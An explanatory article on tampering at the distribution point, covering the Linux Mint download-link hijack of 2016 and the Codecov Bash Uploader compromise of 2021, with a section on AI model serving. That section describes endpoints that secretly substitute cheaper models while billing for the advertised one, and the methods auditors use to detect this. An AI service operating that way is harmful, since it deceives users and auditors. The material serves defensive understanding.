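# Tampering with releases at the distribution point: Linux Mint, Codecov and the serving of AI models

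## From finished release to user: where a copy can be changed

Programmers write source code, a build system turns it into a finished file, and a server sends that file to whoever asks for it. Security engineers call this chain the software supply chain, and an attacker can interfere with any link. An attacker who tampers at the distribution point interferes with the last link, changing what users receive after the release is finished. The finished file is called an artifact, and it may be an installer, a script, a disk image or the file that holds an AI model. A distribution point is any server, storage space, link or service through which an artifact reaches users.

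An attack on source code or on the build corrupts the official release, as when intruders at the software company SolarWinds planted a program that added malicious code during each build. In an attack at the distribution point, the official release stays clean, so anyone who has both it and the altered copy can compare them and find the difference.

SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, lists two threats at this stage, "artifact publication" and "distribution channel". It classes both as build threats, along with tampering with the build process itself, and describes publication as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. Reviewing the source code, however thoroughly, does not check for any of these threats.

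### One file on its way

Linux Mint is a free operating system that people download as an ISO, a single file containing the image of a whole installation disc. The developers upload the finished ISO to a main server. Anyone with an upload password or key can write to that server, as can its administrators and the hosting company's staff. Some makers keep their files in rented cloud storage, where one leaked credential may be enough to let an attacker tamper with downloads. An attacker got in this way in 2021 at Codecov, whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover. According to SLSA, the attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly.

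The download page comes next, and it only links to the ISO. The site's editors can change those links, and so can anyone who breaks into the software that runs the site. A project can therefore protect its files well and still lose control of what people download. In February 2016, intruders broke into Linux Mint's website through WordPress, the software that ran it, and pointed download links to their own server.

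A download link often leads to a mirror, a copy of the main server kept by a university, an internet provider or some other outside organisation. The mirror's operator can also change the files on it. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) tested how carefully projects choose these operators. They rented a server for $200 a month, invented a company called Lockdown Hosting with an administrator called Jeremy Martin, and offered to run public mirrors for five Linux distributions (versions of the Linux operating system). All five accepted, and military and government computers were among the machines that then downloaded files from the mirrors. Admission may be stricter now, eighteen years later, but projects still depend on outsiders to run mirrors. Tails' *download verification*, a design document for a privacy-focused operating system, assumes that third parties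 run the mirrors and could serve malicious files.

The ISO travels from the mirror to the user's machine over the internet, where anyone who controls a network on the way can swap it if the connection is unprotected. Malware already on that machine can falsify any check the user makes, and the Tails designers leave that attacker out of their threat model.

### Stored bytes, pointers and answers

Someone with write access at one of these steps can make three kinds of change, which differ mainly in who can notice them.

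The attacker can overwrite the stored file while leaving its address, name and download page unchanged. Everyone who downloads it from then on, including the maker, gets the altered copy, so anyone with an older copy or a separate record of its contents can detect the change. The Codecov attack was of this kind. *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*, an entry in the list of incidents kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), classifies it under source code, whereas SLSA classifies it under publication. The classification is ambiguous because the file was a shell script, which is both readable source code and the finished product. Publication is the better heading because the attacker changed the copy that users downloaded.

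An attacker can leave the released file alone and change a pointer to it, which is a link, version label or name that tells the user's software which copy to fetch. The Linux Mint intruders changed a link. The genuine ISO stayed where it was, so people who downloaded it by torrent or by a direct link were safe, and inspecting the stored file would have revealed nothing wrong. Detecting such a change requires checking where the pointer leads. Version labels can also be changed. SLSA gives the example of an attacker who moves the tag release_1.2 to a malicious version, so that everyone who requests release 1.2 by name receives that version.

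The attacker can also change the server's answer to a particular request. In selective delivery, a server sends different files to different visitors, depending on the visitor's network address, the time of day or anything else the request reveals. Cappos and colleagues saw that the way distributions supervised their mirrors left room for this. An automatic checker visited each mirror to see that its files were up to date, so an operator who worked out the checker's address could send it correct files while sending malicious ones to chosen users. The researchers did not try this, but they noted that some distributions publicly admitted how easy the checker was to fool. Fedora's system even let a mirror's administrator claim all the users in a range of network addresses for that mirror.

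The Tails project notes that an attacker who controlled its web server could serve malicious content to only some users, which would be much harder to detect. The maker, an outside auditor and most users might all check their copies and find them genuine. Only someone who received the bad copy and compared it with something from another source could raise the alarm.

### Checksums, signatures and HTTPS

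The usual tool for that comparison is a checksum, or hash, which is a short value computed from every byte of a file. Identical copies give the same value, and changing any byte gives a different one. The intruders copied and altered the 64-bit ISO of Linux Mint 17.3 Cinnamon. With the checksum method MD5, the genuine ISO's value begins e71a2aad and the altered ISO's begins 7d590864.

Suppose a user downloads the altered ISO, computes its checksum, and gets 7d590864. Comparing this with the value on the page that supplied the link can't show whether the ISO is genuine, because anyone who can change the link can also change the value beside it. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* made this point soon after the attack. If the attacker has changed the value to 7d590864, the two match, and the user installs the backdoor believing that the ISO is genuine.

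If the user instead checks an independent mirror, or asks a friend who downloaded the same edition a month earlier, they get the value e71a2aad and can see the mismatch. To prevent this, the attacker would have to change every such record as well. Clement Lefebvre, who leads Linux Mint, said the alarm came so fast in 2016 because the project's checksums were published in many places and people found that they contradicted one another. These places have to be independent, because a website that copies its checksums from the hacked page provides no additional check.

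MD5 has a weakness of its own, since researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 value. The practical attacks require the attacker to help make both files, and matching a file that somebody else has already released is far harder. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* therefore overstates the weakness in claiming that an attacker could easily make a backdoored ISO with the genuine one's MD5 value. Still, there is no reason to rely on that difficulty when SHA-256, which SLSA recommends, has no known pairs of this sort.

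With digital signatures, users don't need to find an untouched record of every new checksum. The maker uses a private key to compute a signature from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature matches the file, and nobody can make a valid signature for a different file without the private key. The maker can keep that key off any public-facing server. The Qubes OS project, which makes another security-minded operating system, keeps its master key on a machine with no network connection, according to its *Verifying signatures*.

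Linux Mint's *Verify your ISO image* describes the current procedure. Each mirror holds the ISO, a text file of SHA-256 checksums, and a signature on that text file. The user computes the ISO's checksum and looks for it in the list, then uses the program GPG to check the list's signature against the project's public key. An attacker who altered the ISO could add its new checksum to the list, and the first check would succeed. The signature check would fail unless the attacker had access to the private key. According to CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, the attackers in 2016 compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys.

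A signature protects only users who check it with the right key. Linux Mint already signed its releases in 2016, but *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* found no mention of the signatures on the download page. Anybody can also generate a key and label it with the project's name. An attacker who controls the page can post such a key and sign the altered file with it, and GPG will report a good signature. Qubes OS therefore tells its users not to trust any single website for the key, but to collect its fingerprint, the 40-character string that identifies it, from several unconnected sources such as old discs, slides from a talk or a T-shirt. Checksums have the same problem, but users have to verify a key only once per project, not for each release.

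The designers of Tails concluded that hardly any new users would solve it even once. They withdrew most of their instructions for checking signatures, because the instructions gave people without advanced knowledge no more security than an automatic checksum comparison in the browser, and more chances to make a mistake. Package managers, the programs that install and update software on a Linux machine, commonly check signatures automatically with keys already on the machine. The first installation is more exposed because the user doesn't yet have such a key.

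A valid signature from the right key doesn't prove that a file is safe or that it is the one the user wanted. As Qubes OS points out, a maker can sign a malicious program. *Security*, from The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, lists attacks that require no forgery, such as sending an old release with publicly known security holes or a trusted file other than the one requested.

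HTTPS encrypts the connection between the server and the user, so that nobody in between can read or swap the file. It does not protect against a file or link that was already bad when it left the server. Several readers asked Lefebvre whether HTTPS would have prevented the 2016 attack, and he answered that they would have received ["the exact same hacked information"](Linux Mint) over it.

### An AI model on the same path

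A language model is also a file before anyone uses it. Training produces a checkpoint, a saved set of the numbers (weights) that determine what the model does. The developer tests a checkpoint and approves it for release. If the weights are open, the developer uploads them to a weight host such as Hugging Face, where others can download them. Otherwise the checkpoint goes into the company's internal storage. The people who can change the file at this step are those with upload rights and the administrators of the host or storage. Up to this point, weights can be checked in the same way as an ISO, because a company that downloads them can compute a checksum and compare it with a record from elsewhere.

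Then an operator loads the weights onto its servers and opens an inference endpoint, the network address that receives a prompt and returns the model's answer. The operator chooses which weights to load, at what numerical precision, and whether to add a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. An API router, such as OpenRouter, may sit between the user and the endpoint and pass requests to one or more model providers. Whoever controls the router can alter the request, the choice of model or the reply.

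All three kinds of change are also possible when a model is served through an endpoint. An intruder can replace the stored weights or change the pointer, here the model's name or version label, so that it leads to another checkpoint. The endpoint can also treat a particular request differently from the rest. Answering with a different model or version from the one named is called model substitution, and a provider may do it unintentionally, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substitution, considers a provider that sends a fraction of requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper model and bills them all at the advertised model's price. No single response is enough to reveal this. Selective delivery takes extra work on a file server, but an endpoint computes each answer afresh, so handling requests differently is part of its normal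 operation.

The main difference from downloaded software is that the user of a hosted model receives only answers and has no file to checksum. Checksums of the answers would not help, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and an endpoint serving the correct model can return different texts for the same prompt. Two different answers therefore don't show that anything is wrong, whereas two different checksums for the same Linux Mint ISO in 2016 showed that something was wrong with one of the copies.

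Honest operators also vary how they serve a model, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* sorted 36 endpoints that served one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter. It set ten apart because they ran the weights at roughly 4-bit precision, documented a system prompt of their own, or ignored the user's setting for how random the wording should be. It is debatable whether a model run at a quarter of its usual 16-bit precision is still the model its developer reviewed. A checksum would at least show that the bytes had changed, which users can't tell from the text of an answer.

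Outsiders have to infer from many answers which model is being served. An auditor who has the weights can run the model privately and test whether a batch of returned texts could plausibly have come from it. With a closed model, outsiders have no such reference copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes them as seeing a fixed interface and having to check after the fact, with no control over internal logging. Only the operator's staff can compare the running weights with the approved ones, unless the hardware supplies attestation, a signed statement from a processor about the code or weights loaded on it.

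## Linux Mint, 2016: the download links were changed

Linux Mint's website ran on WordPress, and its download pages took their links from a database. In February 2016 intruders placed a backdoor, a program that let them back in at will, in the folder that held the site's visual theme. It gave them a shell (a command line on the server) with the rights of www-data, the account that runs the web server. Clement Lefebvre described the break-in on the Linux Mint blog and in replies to readers' comments. He explained that the shell let the intruders change anything in the database, including the download links and the MD5 checksums.

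Lefebvre did not know how the attackers had uploaded the backdoor. The WordPress installation was about a day old, ran the latest version and had no plugins, but it used a new theme called Sydney, and he thought its file permissions were too loose. *FAQ* (Goddijn, 2016) passes on a Network World article that blames a flaw in a WordPress plugin, but Lefebvre contradicted this in his replies. By 24 February he also knew of PHP backdoors that were already on the project's forum, so the attackers may not have first got in through the new WordPress site. According to Softpedia, a Twitter user had warned Linux Mint on 16 January that people were selling its forum database, and the project did not respond.

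### The mirrors stayed clean

Visitors to the download page chose an edition of Linux Mint and then clicked on one of the mirrors listed for it. The intruders kept the mirrors' names but changed the addresses they linked to. A reader in New Zealand clicked on the links for the University of Canterbury and Xnet, and both led to the intruders' server. The two copies had the same wrong MD5 value, beginning 7d590864, which Lefebvre confirmed was that of the altered ISO. Attackers also altered download links at CPUID, a maker of hardware-monitoring tools, in 2026.

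By Lefebvre's account, the intruders changed the website, and its links stopped leading to the mirrors. Many retellings wrongly suggest that the intruders altered the official file. Have I Been Pwned's *Linux Mint*, an entry in a register of data breaches, has "the ISO infected with a backdoor". The confusion may come from the hacker, who used the name Peace and gave an interview to the news site ZDNet. Peace's account is broader than Lefebvre's. According to the passage that OODA Loop reproduces, Peace replaced one of the 64-bit ISOs with a modified one and later decided to "replace all mirrors" for every version on the site.

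A mirror operator posted the best check on this in the blog's comments. He verified the signature on the project's list of SHA-256 checksums, which dated from 6 January, and found that all fourteen ISOs on his server matched the list. One reader disputed Lefebvre's statement that torrents and direct links were safe, reporting wrong MD5 values for a torrent and for a file from HEAnet, an Irish mirror. But he did not give the values, and an incomplete download also produces a wrong checksum. Another reader found that the 64-bit Cinnamon ISO from HEAnet matched the signed list.

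Peace's remark about every version may be partly true. Lefebvre found altered links only for the 64-bit edition with Cinnamon, one of several desktop designs Linux Mint offers. But he also found an altered 32-bit ISO on the intruders' server and thought they were preparing a further step. A reader who chose the MATE edition on 21 February twice received Cinnamon instead, which would fit an attempt to point other editions' links at the same altered file.

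### From 19 to 21 February

Lefebvre first announced that the attack affected only people who had downloaded the edition on 20 February, but this was too narrow. Level 3, a network operator that CenturyLink later bought, examined its traffic data and the altered ISO, and published the results in CenturyLink's *The Linux Mint Backdoor*. The attacker started building the ISO on 17 February and finished it on the 19th. Between the 19th and the 21st, download traffic shifted to the attacker's servers three times.

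Readers' records match Level 3's account. One reader found in his browser history that he had downloaded the ISO at 13:06 on 19 February from 5.104.175.212, the address Lefebvre published as the intruders' server. Anyone who downloaded the ISO that day and trusted the announced date would have had no reason to check the file.

The earliest public notice of the attack that Level 3 could find was a post on the Linux Mint forum at 18:40 UTC on 20 February. By 01:44 UTC on the 21st, Lefebvre's team had confirmed the attack and believed it had removed the bad links, but readers then reported that the download pages still led to the altered ISO. One of them, who was downloading ISOs in bulk with wget, noticed an unfamiliar IP address and a link to a PHP script where he expected an ISO. Lefebvre replied that this was a second attack and that he was shutting the server down. Level 3 dates that decision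 to shortly after 03:02 UTC.

Lefebvre suspected that the intruders had used something left over from the first break-in. Whoever was using this second backdoor connected from Russia, or through a relay there, and flooded Lefebvre's internet connection with traffic to stop him from taking the site down. He traced the servers hosting the altered ISOs to Sofia, Bulgaria, and to the names of three people. The hosting company, Verdina, then wrote that a customer had rented the servers and that it had suspended them. The Bulgarian address is therefore evidence of where the files were, but very little evidence of who put them there.

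### What the altered ISO did

The altered ISO installed a working copy of Linux Mint along with a bot called Tsunami, also known as Kaiten, which connects to a chat server over IRC, an old group chat protocol, and waits for commands. Its code dates from 2001, and Level 3 found that the attacker's version did the same things as the published one. Whoever controlled the chat server could order infected machines to flood a target with traffic, a denial-of-service attack, or to download files and run any command. Downloading files and running commands matters more to the machine's owner, because it lets the attacker install anything else, such as a program that records passwords. Lefebvre said that the ISO was harmless as a stored file. The backdoor opened once somebody ran the system from a disc or installed it.

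The attacker's work was crude. The bot's source code was left on the disk image as /var/lib/man.cy, so users could easily check for it. The compiled program was in the same directory, named apt-cache after a real Linux tool. Two scheduled tasks ran a short script that restarted the bot whenever it stopped. The attacker had installed development packages to compile the bot and left them in place, so the altered image contained more than 1,500 items that were not in the genuine one.

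The bot's settings listed four control servers. The attacker had registered the domain of only one, absentvodka.com, by the time the links changed, so the other three did not work. Several people who installed the altered system complained that it could reach their router but could not open any website. One of them traced this to a failure in DNS, the service that turns domain names into network addresses. Lefebvre thought the backdoor could not make its first connection without DNS, so the attacker may never have gained control of some of the computers.

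### How many people received it

The two independent figures for the scale of the attack are both rough. Peace told ZDNet that a "few hundred" installations were under their control. *Hacker Explains How He Put “Backdoor” in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads*, an excerpt from the interview, compares this with more than a thousand downloads that day, but doesn't make clear whether those include genuine copies. Level 3 estimated from its own data that people had downloaded the altered ISO hundreds of times. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some people may have downloaded the ISO without installing it. Peace was also selling stolen data and had a reason to exaggerate, but Level 3's estimate suggests the claim is at least plausible.

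The theft from the forum affected far more people. Have I Been Pwned lists almost 145,000 accounts. According to The Register (2016), the stolen data included email addresses, private messages and encrypted passwords that an attacker could recover by trial and error.

Some details of the attack come only from Peace, including that Peace got in through a vulnerability found in January, had Lefebvre's login for the site's administration panel, repacked the ISO in a few hours, and wanted to build a botnet. Peace also claimed to have copied the forum on 28 January and again on 18 February. The Twitter warning of 16 January came twelve days before the first date, so either Peace left out an earlier copy or someone else had also taken one.

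### Two checksums for the same ISO

gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that the intruders also changed the published checksum so that the altered ISO would pass. The blog's readers disagreed about this, but the evidence for it doesn't rest only on the hacker's testimony. When a reader asked what the attack had affected, Lefebvre named both the links and the MD5 values. Another reader still had the download page for the 64-bit Cinnamon edition open in his browser, and it showed 7d590864618866c225ede058f1ba61f0, the value of the altered ISO.

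This reader had downloaded the ISO twice and got the genuine file each time, with the value beginning e71a2aad. So at least once the page offered a genuine file with a bad checksum, and the file failed the check. The same page could falsely reassure people who received the altered ISO. One user wrote that they had checked the MD5 value on Saturday, installed the system, and only later learned that the copy was bad. They did not say which value they had compared it with, but the one on the hacked page would have matched.

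The intruders could not change the copies of the genuine checksums on mirrors such as HEAnet, and Lefebvre credited these copies for the quick alarm. The alarm was quick for an attack of this type, but judging by the reader's browser history, the altered ISO had been available for roughly a day or more before the first forum post.

Duplication helps only if somebody compares the copies. It protected people who came after the first report of a conflict, but not those who had already installed the system. It also worked because the altered value was public, so people who knew the right one could see it.

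A Linux Mint ISO also contains a file of MD5 values for its own contents, which lets the disc check itself for damage. Level 3 found that the attacker had prepared a new version of this file to match the altered contents but never replaced the original with it. A user who ran the disc's check would have got an error. The check would have caught the tampering only because of this mistake, since anyone who can alter the contents can alter the list as well.

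### The argument over MD5

Micah Lee, a journalist who writes about security, published *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* on the day of the attack. He criticized Linux Mint for telling people to check their downloads with MD5, which he called entirely broken, and for not telling them about the better method it already had.

A commenter on Lee's post disputed the first point. He argued that researchers could make two new files with the same MD5 value (a collision), but the intruders would have had to match an existing ISO (a second preimage). Lee replied with examples from 2005 and 2008 in which researchers had made pairs of valid documents and pairs of security certificates with equal MD5 values. The commenter pointed out that the researchers had made both items in each pair. He also quoted the team behind the certificates, who knew of no method for finding a second preimage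 that was essentially easier than the expected effort, which is proportional to 2^n for an n-bit checksum, or 2^128 for MD5. Lee conceded that finding a second preimage seemed to take much more work than finding a collision.

The attack supports the commenter's point, since the altered ISO matched none of the genuine checksums and the intruders changed the displayed value instead. MD5 is still vulnerable to insiders. Someone who controlled the genuine ISO before its release could prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same MD5 value, publish the harmless one, and swap them later. The harmful copy would then match the checksums on every mirror, and the method that exposed the 2016 attack would fail. Checking SHA-256 values instead would prevent this.

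Lefebvre answered that the project already used both kinds and would probably show SHA-256 by default, but that this would have made no difference because the hacker would have replaced the SHA-256 value in the same way. Lee agreed with him on this point.

Lee's second criticism, that the download page did not mention the signed SHA-256 list, is harder to answer. One reader of the Linux Mint blog added that the project's release announcements included MD5 values and a link to the signature, but not the SHA-256 list that the signature covered. People who looked there for the better check would have found only half of it. When another reader proposed signatures, Lefebvre praised duplication and the community, and mentioned the signed list only in answer to a different question.

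Signatures would not have protected everyone. When the mirror operator verified the list, GPG reported a good signature but warned that nothing showed the key belonged to its supposed owner. Lee told his critics that he looks for a key's fingerprint in several places, much as Qubes OS advises, and that he often still has the key from an earlier download. First-time users have no such key. In February 2016 duplicated checksums helped first-time users indirectly, because the few people who compared the checksums raised the alarm.

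### What Linux Mint changed

The official package repository, from which installed systems fetch their updates, was untouched, so the project could still use it to reach people who had installed the altered copy. The antivirus company Avast analysed the ISO for Linux Mint within a day, and the project then sent out an update that searched for the bot's files. According to Neowin's *Mint Update now checks for TSUNAMI backdoor*, the update did not remove anything but displayed instructions to disconnect at once, download Linux Mint again and reinstall it. This was sensible because the attacker could have used the bot to install other things that the update did not check for. Kaspersky, another security company, blocked some of the addresses that the bot contacted.

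Linux Mint's *Monthly News* (2016) lists the lasting changes. The project restricted what its web servers could do and hired Sucuri, a website security company, to monitor them and put a firewall in front of them. It moved almost all its sites to HTTPS, with the blog still to follow. The project also admitted that it had displayed MD5 as the main check while users had to look for SHA-256 and GPG, and promised to make both more prominent. By December a reader of Lee's post had noticed that version 18 used SHA-256.

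Lefebvre had also said during the attack that he wanted to buy more servers and separate the services, so that someone who broke into WordPress would reach only WordPress. Separating the services would address the cause more directly than any change to the checksums, because the intruders needed only one weak, day-old installation to reach the database that held the site's download links.

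## Codecov, 2021: the script in cloud storage was changed

Codecov had accidentally published a key to its own cloud storage. Anyone who found the key could overwrite a file that customers' machines downloaded and ran many times a day, so the intruder did not have to break into a website or change a link.

SecurityWeek's *Codecov Bash Uploader Dev Tool Compromised in Supply Chain Hack* cites Codecov's claim that more than 29,000 enterprises used its test-coverage service. The coverage measurements come from customers' continuous-integration (CI) systems, which are servers that follow steps written by the team to build and test a program whenever a programmer submits a change. Codecov's customers included a step that fetched a shell script, the Bash Uploader, from codecov.io/bash and ran it. The script identified the CI system it was running on, gathered the test reports and sent them to Codecov.

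The usual way to run the script is to pipe the download straight into the shell. The program curl fetches the script, and the shell executes it as it arrives. The script is never saved to disk, so there is no file to checksum beforehand or examine afterward. The altered Linux Mint ISO did not affect anyone who had installed the system before the 2016 attack. But a CI system fetches a new copy of the Codecov script on every run, so a customer with a year of clean runs could get the altered script on the next one.

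Many customers ran the script without typing the command themselves, through ready-made components that Codecov had built for GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise, three services that run CI systems for other companies. The attack affected these components too.

### A key inside a public Docker image

A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. Codecov published one for customers who wanted to run its service on their own computers. Docker builds an image from a list of instructions and stores the result of each as a separate layer that later instructions can't alter. Baeldung explains that deleting a file in a later layer hides it from the finished image, but the file still exists in the earlier layer. Truffle Security's *How secrets leak out of Docker images* demonstrates this with a file of passwords. One instruction copies the file into the image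 and the next deletes it, but anyone who opens the earlier layer can still read the passwords.

According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the attacker found an HMAC key for a Google Cloud Storage account in an intermediate layer of the public image. The storage service accepts requests signed with such a key as coming from the account's owner. This account could write to the storage that held the Bash Uploader, so the attacker replaced the script there, and customers received the new version from the usual address. Codecov does not explain why the image's build process needed a key with write access. The attacker could not have replaced the script with a read-only key.

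Customers who ran the image on their own computers were probably the safest, because their CI systems normally fetched the uploader from their own installation. Codecov considered it very unlikely that the attack had affected them.

### The added line

The attacker left the script working and added a single command, which Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) prints. The command sent the attacker's server the address of the code repository that the CI system was testing, along with every environment variable on the machine. It displayed no progress messages, gave up after half a second, and counted as successful even when it failed, so a build finished normally, with a genuine coverage report, whether or not the attacker's server had answered. The uploader normally sent data to an outside server, so one more outgoing request was unlikely to attract attention.

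Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. Teams use them to give passwords to a CI system without writing the passwords into the source code. A build may need one password to download private code, another to upload the finished program and another to install it on a live server. Any program that runs during a build step can read all the variables that the step receives, including those it doesn't need.

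Aptible's *Codecov Bash Uploader Compromise* (2021) describes how the attack affected the company, which hosts applications. The settings for its two affected repositories contained a read-only access token for GitHub, where Aptible stored its source code, a password for uploading Docker images and a password for installing applications. None of these is needed to measure test coverage. Aptible replaced all three on the day Codecov announced the attack, but the attacker had already used the GitHub token to download several repositories. Aptible's audit found that nobody had used the two passwords.

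### One customer's comparison

The attacker first altered the script on 31 January 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate periods between then and 1 April when the altered version was in place. A customer could therefore receive the altered script on one run and the genuine one on the next, and an occasional check could easily miss the change.

A customer, whom Codecov has not named, discovered the attack on the morning of 1 April. The customer downloaded the script, found that its SHA-256 checksum differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub, and wrote to Codecov's security address. The storage key gave the attacker no access to GitHub, so the checksum there was still correct. Independent copies of a checksum had also exposed the Linux Mint attack. A CI system can make the same comparison on every run by saving the script to a file, computing its checksum and stopping if it doesn't match.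 Codecov told customers who had done this that the attack might not have affected them.

Few customers can have been checking the script's checksum regularly, or one of them would probably have reported a mismatch before the ninth week. Codecov acknowledged in its post-mortem that it had always offered a way to validate the script but had not documented it properly. About two months after the public notice, it added that some of its own integrations with other vendors had not used the check. This mattered more than the poor documentation, because customers who used these integrations had left fetching the script to Codecov and had little reason to add their own check. A mismatch is also easy to dismiss, since any ordinary update to a script changes its checksum.

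### Two weeks without a public warning

Codecov repaired the script on 1 April and published its notice on 15 April. On 29 April it added the internet addresses the attacker had used to the notice, and began showing customers which of their repositories were affected and the names of the variables that might have leaked. By then Codecov had obtained a partial set of the stolen variables, with the secret values blacked out.

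The attacker was using stolen credentials during the two weeks in between. Coalition's *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach* dates the copying of the company's repositories to 12 April. Mercari (2021), a Japanese online marketplace company, found that somebody had entered its GitHub account several times from 31 January onwards and repeatedly between 13 and 18 April. Twilio, which provides messaging and calling services to other companies, also reported that its repositories were copied before Codecov notified it.

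Codecov said it delayed because the investigation was complex and it wanted to give accurate information. It was also working with federal investigators. But customers could have protected themselves without a complete account. A short message on 2 April telling everyone to replace their credentials could have prevented at least the copying at Coalition and some of the later access at Mercari. Secrecy would have hidden little from the attacker, who could no longer alter the script.

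Mercari later made a similar choice. It found personal information in the stolen code on 27 April but waited until 21 May to announce it, because it feared that an early announcement would lead to further attacks. It had a better argument for waiting, since it used the time to find and replace the other credentials in the stolen code.

### From a build variable to customers' data

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) cites investigators who said the hackers had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks. TechRadar's *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks* adds that the hackers copied the credentials automatically. The data-streaming company Confluent put the number of affected customers at more than 1,000, without naming a source. Both figures may be right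 if the hackers collected variables from many more companies than they entered.

Far fewer companies came forward. In mid-May The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code* counted four: HashiCorp, Confluent, Twilio and Rapid7. It missed Aptible, which had posted its notice on 27 April, and Coalition, which had published its report by 7 May. Victims are also not always required to report an incident, and Coalition pointed out that no privacy law obliged it to disclose this one.

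In most of the published cases, the attacker used a leaked token to copy private source code from GitHub, and the code contained information that should not have been there. The security company Rapid7 had run the uploader on a single CI server that built internal tools. This exposed some of the tools' source code, which held internal credentials and data about security alerts at some of its customers (Rapid7, 2021). Twilio found a small number of customers' email addresses in one copied repository. The work-management company monday.com told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the intruders had seen a read-only copy of its source code. Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021) reports that they had also opened a file listing the web addresses of some customers' public forms.

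Of these companies, Mercari reported the largest losses. Its rules prohibited storing personal information on GitHub, but the stolen code included 17,085 records of payments to marketplace users in 2013 and 2014, with bank account numbers and account holders' names. It also included records about business partners and employees. In its final count in August, Mercari put the total at 27,927 records and said it knew of no harm from their misuse.

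Most of these companies learned of the copying from GitHub, which had noticed it. GitHub warned Twilio and Coalition on 22 April and Mercari on 23 April. Coalition had not received Codecov's notice because it had already stopped using the service. But it had not cancelled a read-only token that Codecov used to access its GitHub account, and GitHub told it that this token might have leaked. A company that drops a supplier therefore also has to cancel the supplier's credentials.

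Other companies had safeguards that limited the damage before anyone knew the script was bad, although these would not have revealed the change. Red Hat's internal build system had no outgoing connection to the internet, so the altered script could not have sent anything from there even if it had run, according to *codecov* (Sampaio, 2021), a bug report to which Red Hat's security staff added their findings. One Red Hat component used Codecov in an outside CI system, but the job that ran it held no secrets. *Codecov bash uploader security issue* describes a customer that escaped harm by using a CircleCI feature that controls which jobs receive which secrets.

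### HashiCorp's release-signing key

HashiCorp, which makes Terraform and other tools for managing cloud servers, announced in *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) that a small number of its CI pipelines had used the affected script. Those pipelines' environment variables included the private GPG key HashiCorp used to sign the checksums of its releases.

This key protected HashiCorp's own distribution point. HashiCorp's *Verify archive* tells users to download the program, the list of SHA-256 checksums and the signature on that list from the same site, releases.hashicorp.com. As at Linux Mint, if an intruder replaced both the program and the list, only the signature would expose the change. An intruder who also had the private key could sign the false list, and GPG would report a good signature from HashiCorp's real key. Checking the key's fingerprint against several unconnected sources would not reveal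 the tampering.

To give users an altered program, the attacker would have needed more than the key, such as access to HashiCorp's release site or some other way to deliver the file. HashiCorp therefore examined logs, signatures and the storage system's records, and compared its releases with copies it knew to be good. It found no altered releases and no evidence that anyone had used the key. The comparison is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the exposed key, but it covers only what HashiCorp stored. It could not detect an altered file that someone had signed with the key and sent to a particular victim by another route.

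HashiCorp revoked the exposed key on 22 April, almost twelve weeks after the first alteration of Codecov's script. It checked its existing releases and signed them again with a new key, but it also had to update software that trusted the old one. Terraform automatically downloads add-ons called providers and checks their signatures, which protects users who would never run GPG themselves. Older versions accepted only the exposed key. HashiCorp released updated versions of Terraform on 26 April but temporarily left the old signatures in place so that existing installations would keep working. Users who didn't upgrade therefore still had a program that accepted the exposed key. Some older versions also began to label genuine providers "self-signed", and HashiCorp had to tell users that this was expected.

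An attack on one company's storage bucket had therefore weakened the main protection at another company's release site. The damage would have been worse if HashiCorp had used a single key for everything, but its signatures for macOS, Windows and Linux packages were unaffected. Confluent replaced its own signing key as a precaution. In *Codecov Releases Security Update*, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised Codecov's users to revoke and reissue any certificates that might have leaked.

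Qubes OS avoids this danger by keeping its master key offline, but a company that signs releases automatically has to let some connected machine use a key. HashiCorp faced the problem again in January 2023, when CircleCI warned its customers of a security incident. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) reported no unauthorized access, but the company decided to replace every secret stored in CircleCI or connected to it, including the key that signs its Linux packages.

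### Which remedies would have stopped the attack

Codecov now builds its public Docker images either by squashing the layers into one, so that deleted files don't remain in the image, or by using a multistage build, which copies only the necessary results into the final image. This would have stopped the 2021 attack at its first step, because the attacker would have found no key. It doesn't protect against a storage key leaking some other way, such as through an employee's laptop. Codecov also replaced its old images and removed earlier versions from Docker Hub, the public site that hosted them. It could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, so it still had to revoke the key.

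Codecov built a tool that records when each key was created, audits its use and enforces regular replacement. Regular replacement would have stopped the attack only if Codecov had changed the key after the attacker found it and before 31 January, and the company hasn't published the date of that discovery. The next image might also have contained the new key, since the build process had included the old one. Auditing could have exposed requests from an unfamiliar address, which would probably have shortened the attack. Limiting each key to what its job requires would have been a more reliable defence, but Codecov does not list this among its remedies.

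Codecov also set up alerts that notify its staff of any change to the stored uploader. An alert on 31 January could have cut the two-month attack to a few hours or less, depending on how fast somebody responded. Every CI run that fetched the script before the response would still have sent its secrets to the attacker. Alerts are useful against an attacker who keeps switching the file back and forth, because the storage service can report every write as it happens. A company that only checks its script against the original once a day can miss a change that lasts an hour. Alerts also work when the attacker has a valid key, provided that the same key can't turn them off and that someone at the company knows which changes were intended.

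An alert on changes to the stored file would not have helped Linux Mint, because the ISOs on its mirrors never changed. The project would have needed an alert on the database that held its download links. Neither alert would detect a server that kept the genuine file in storage and sent a different one to chosen visitors.

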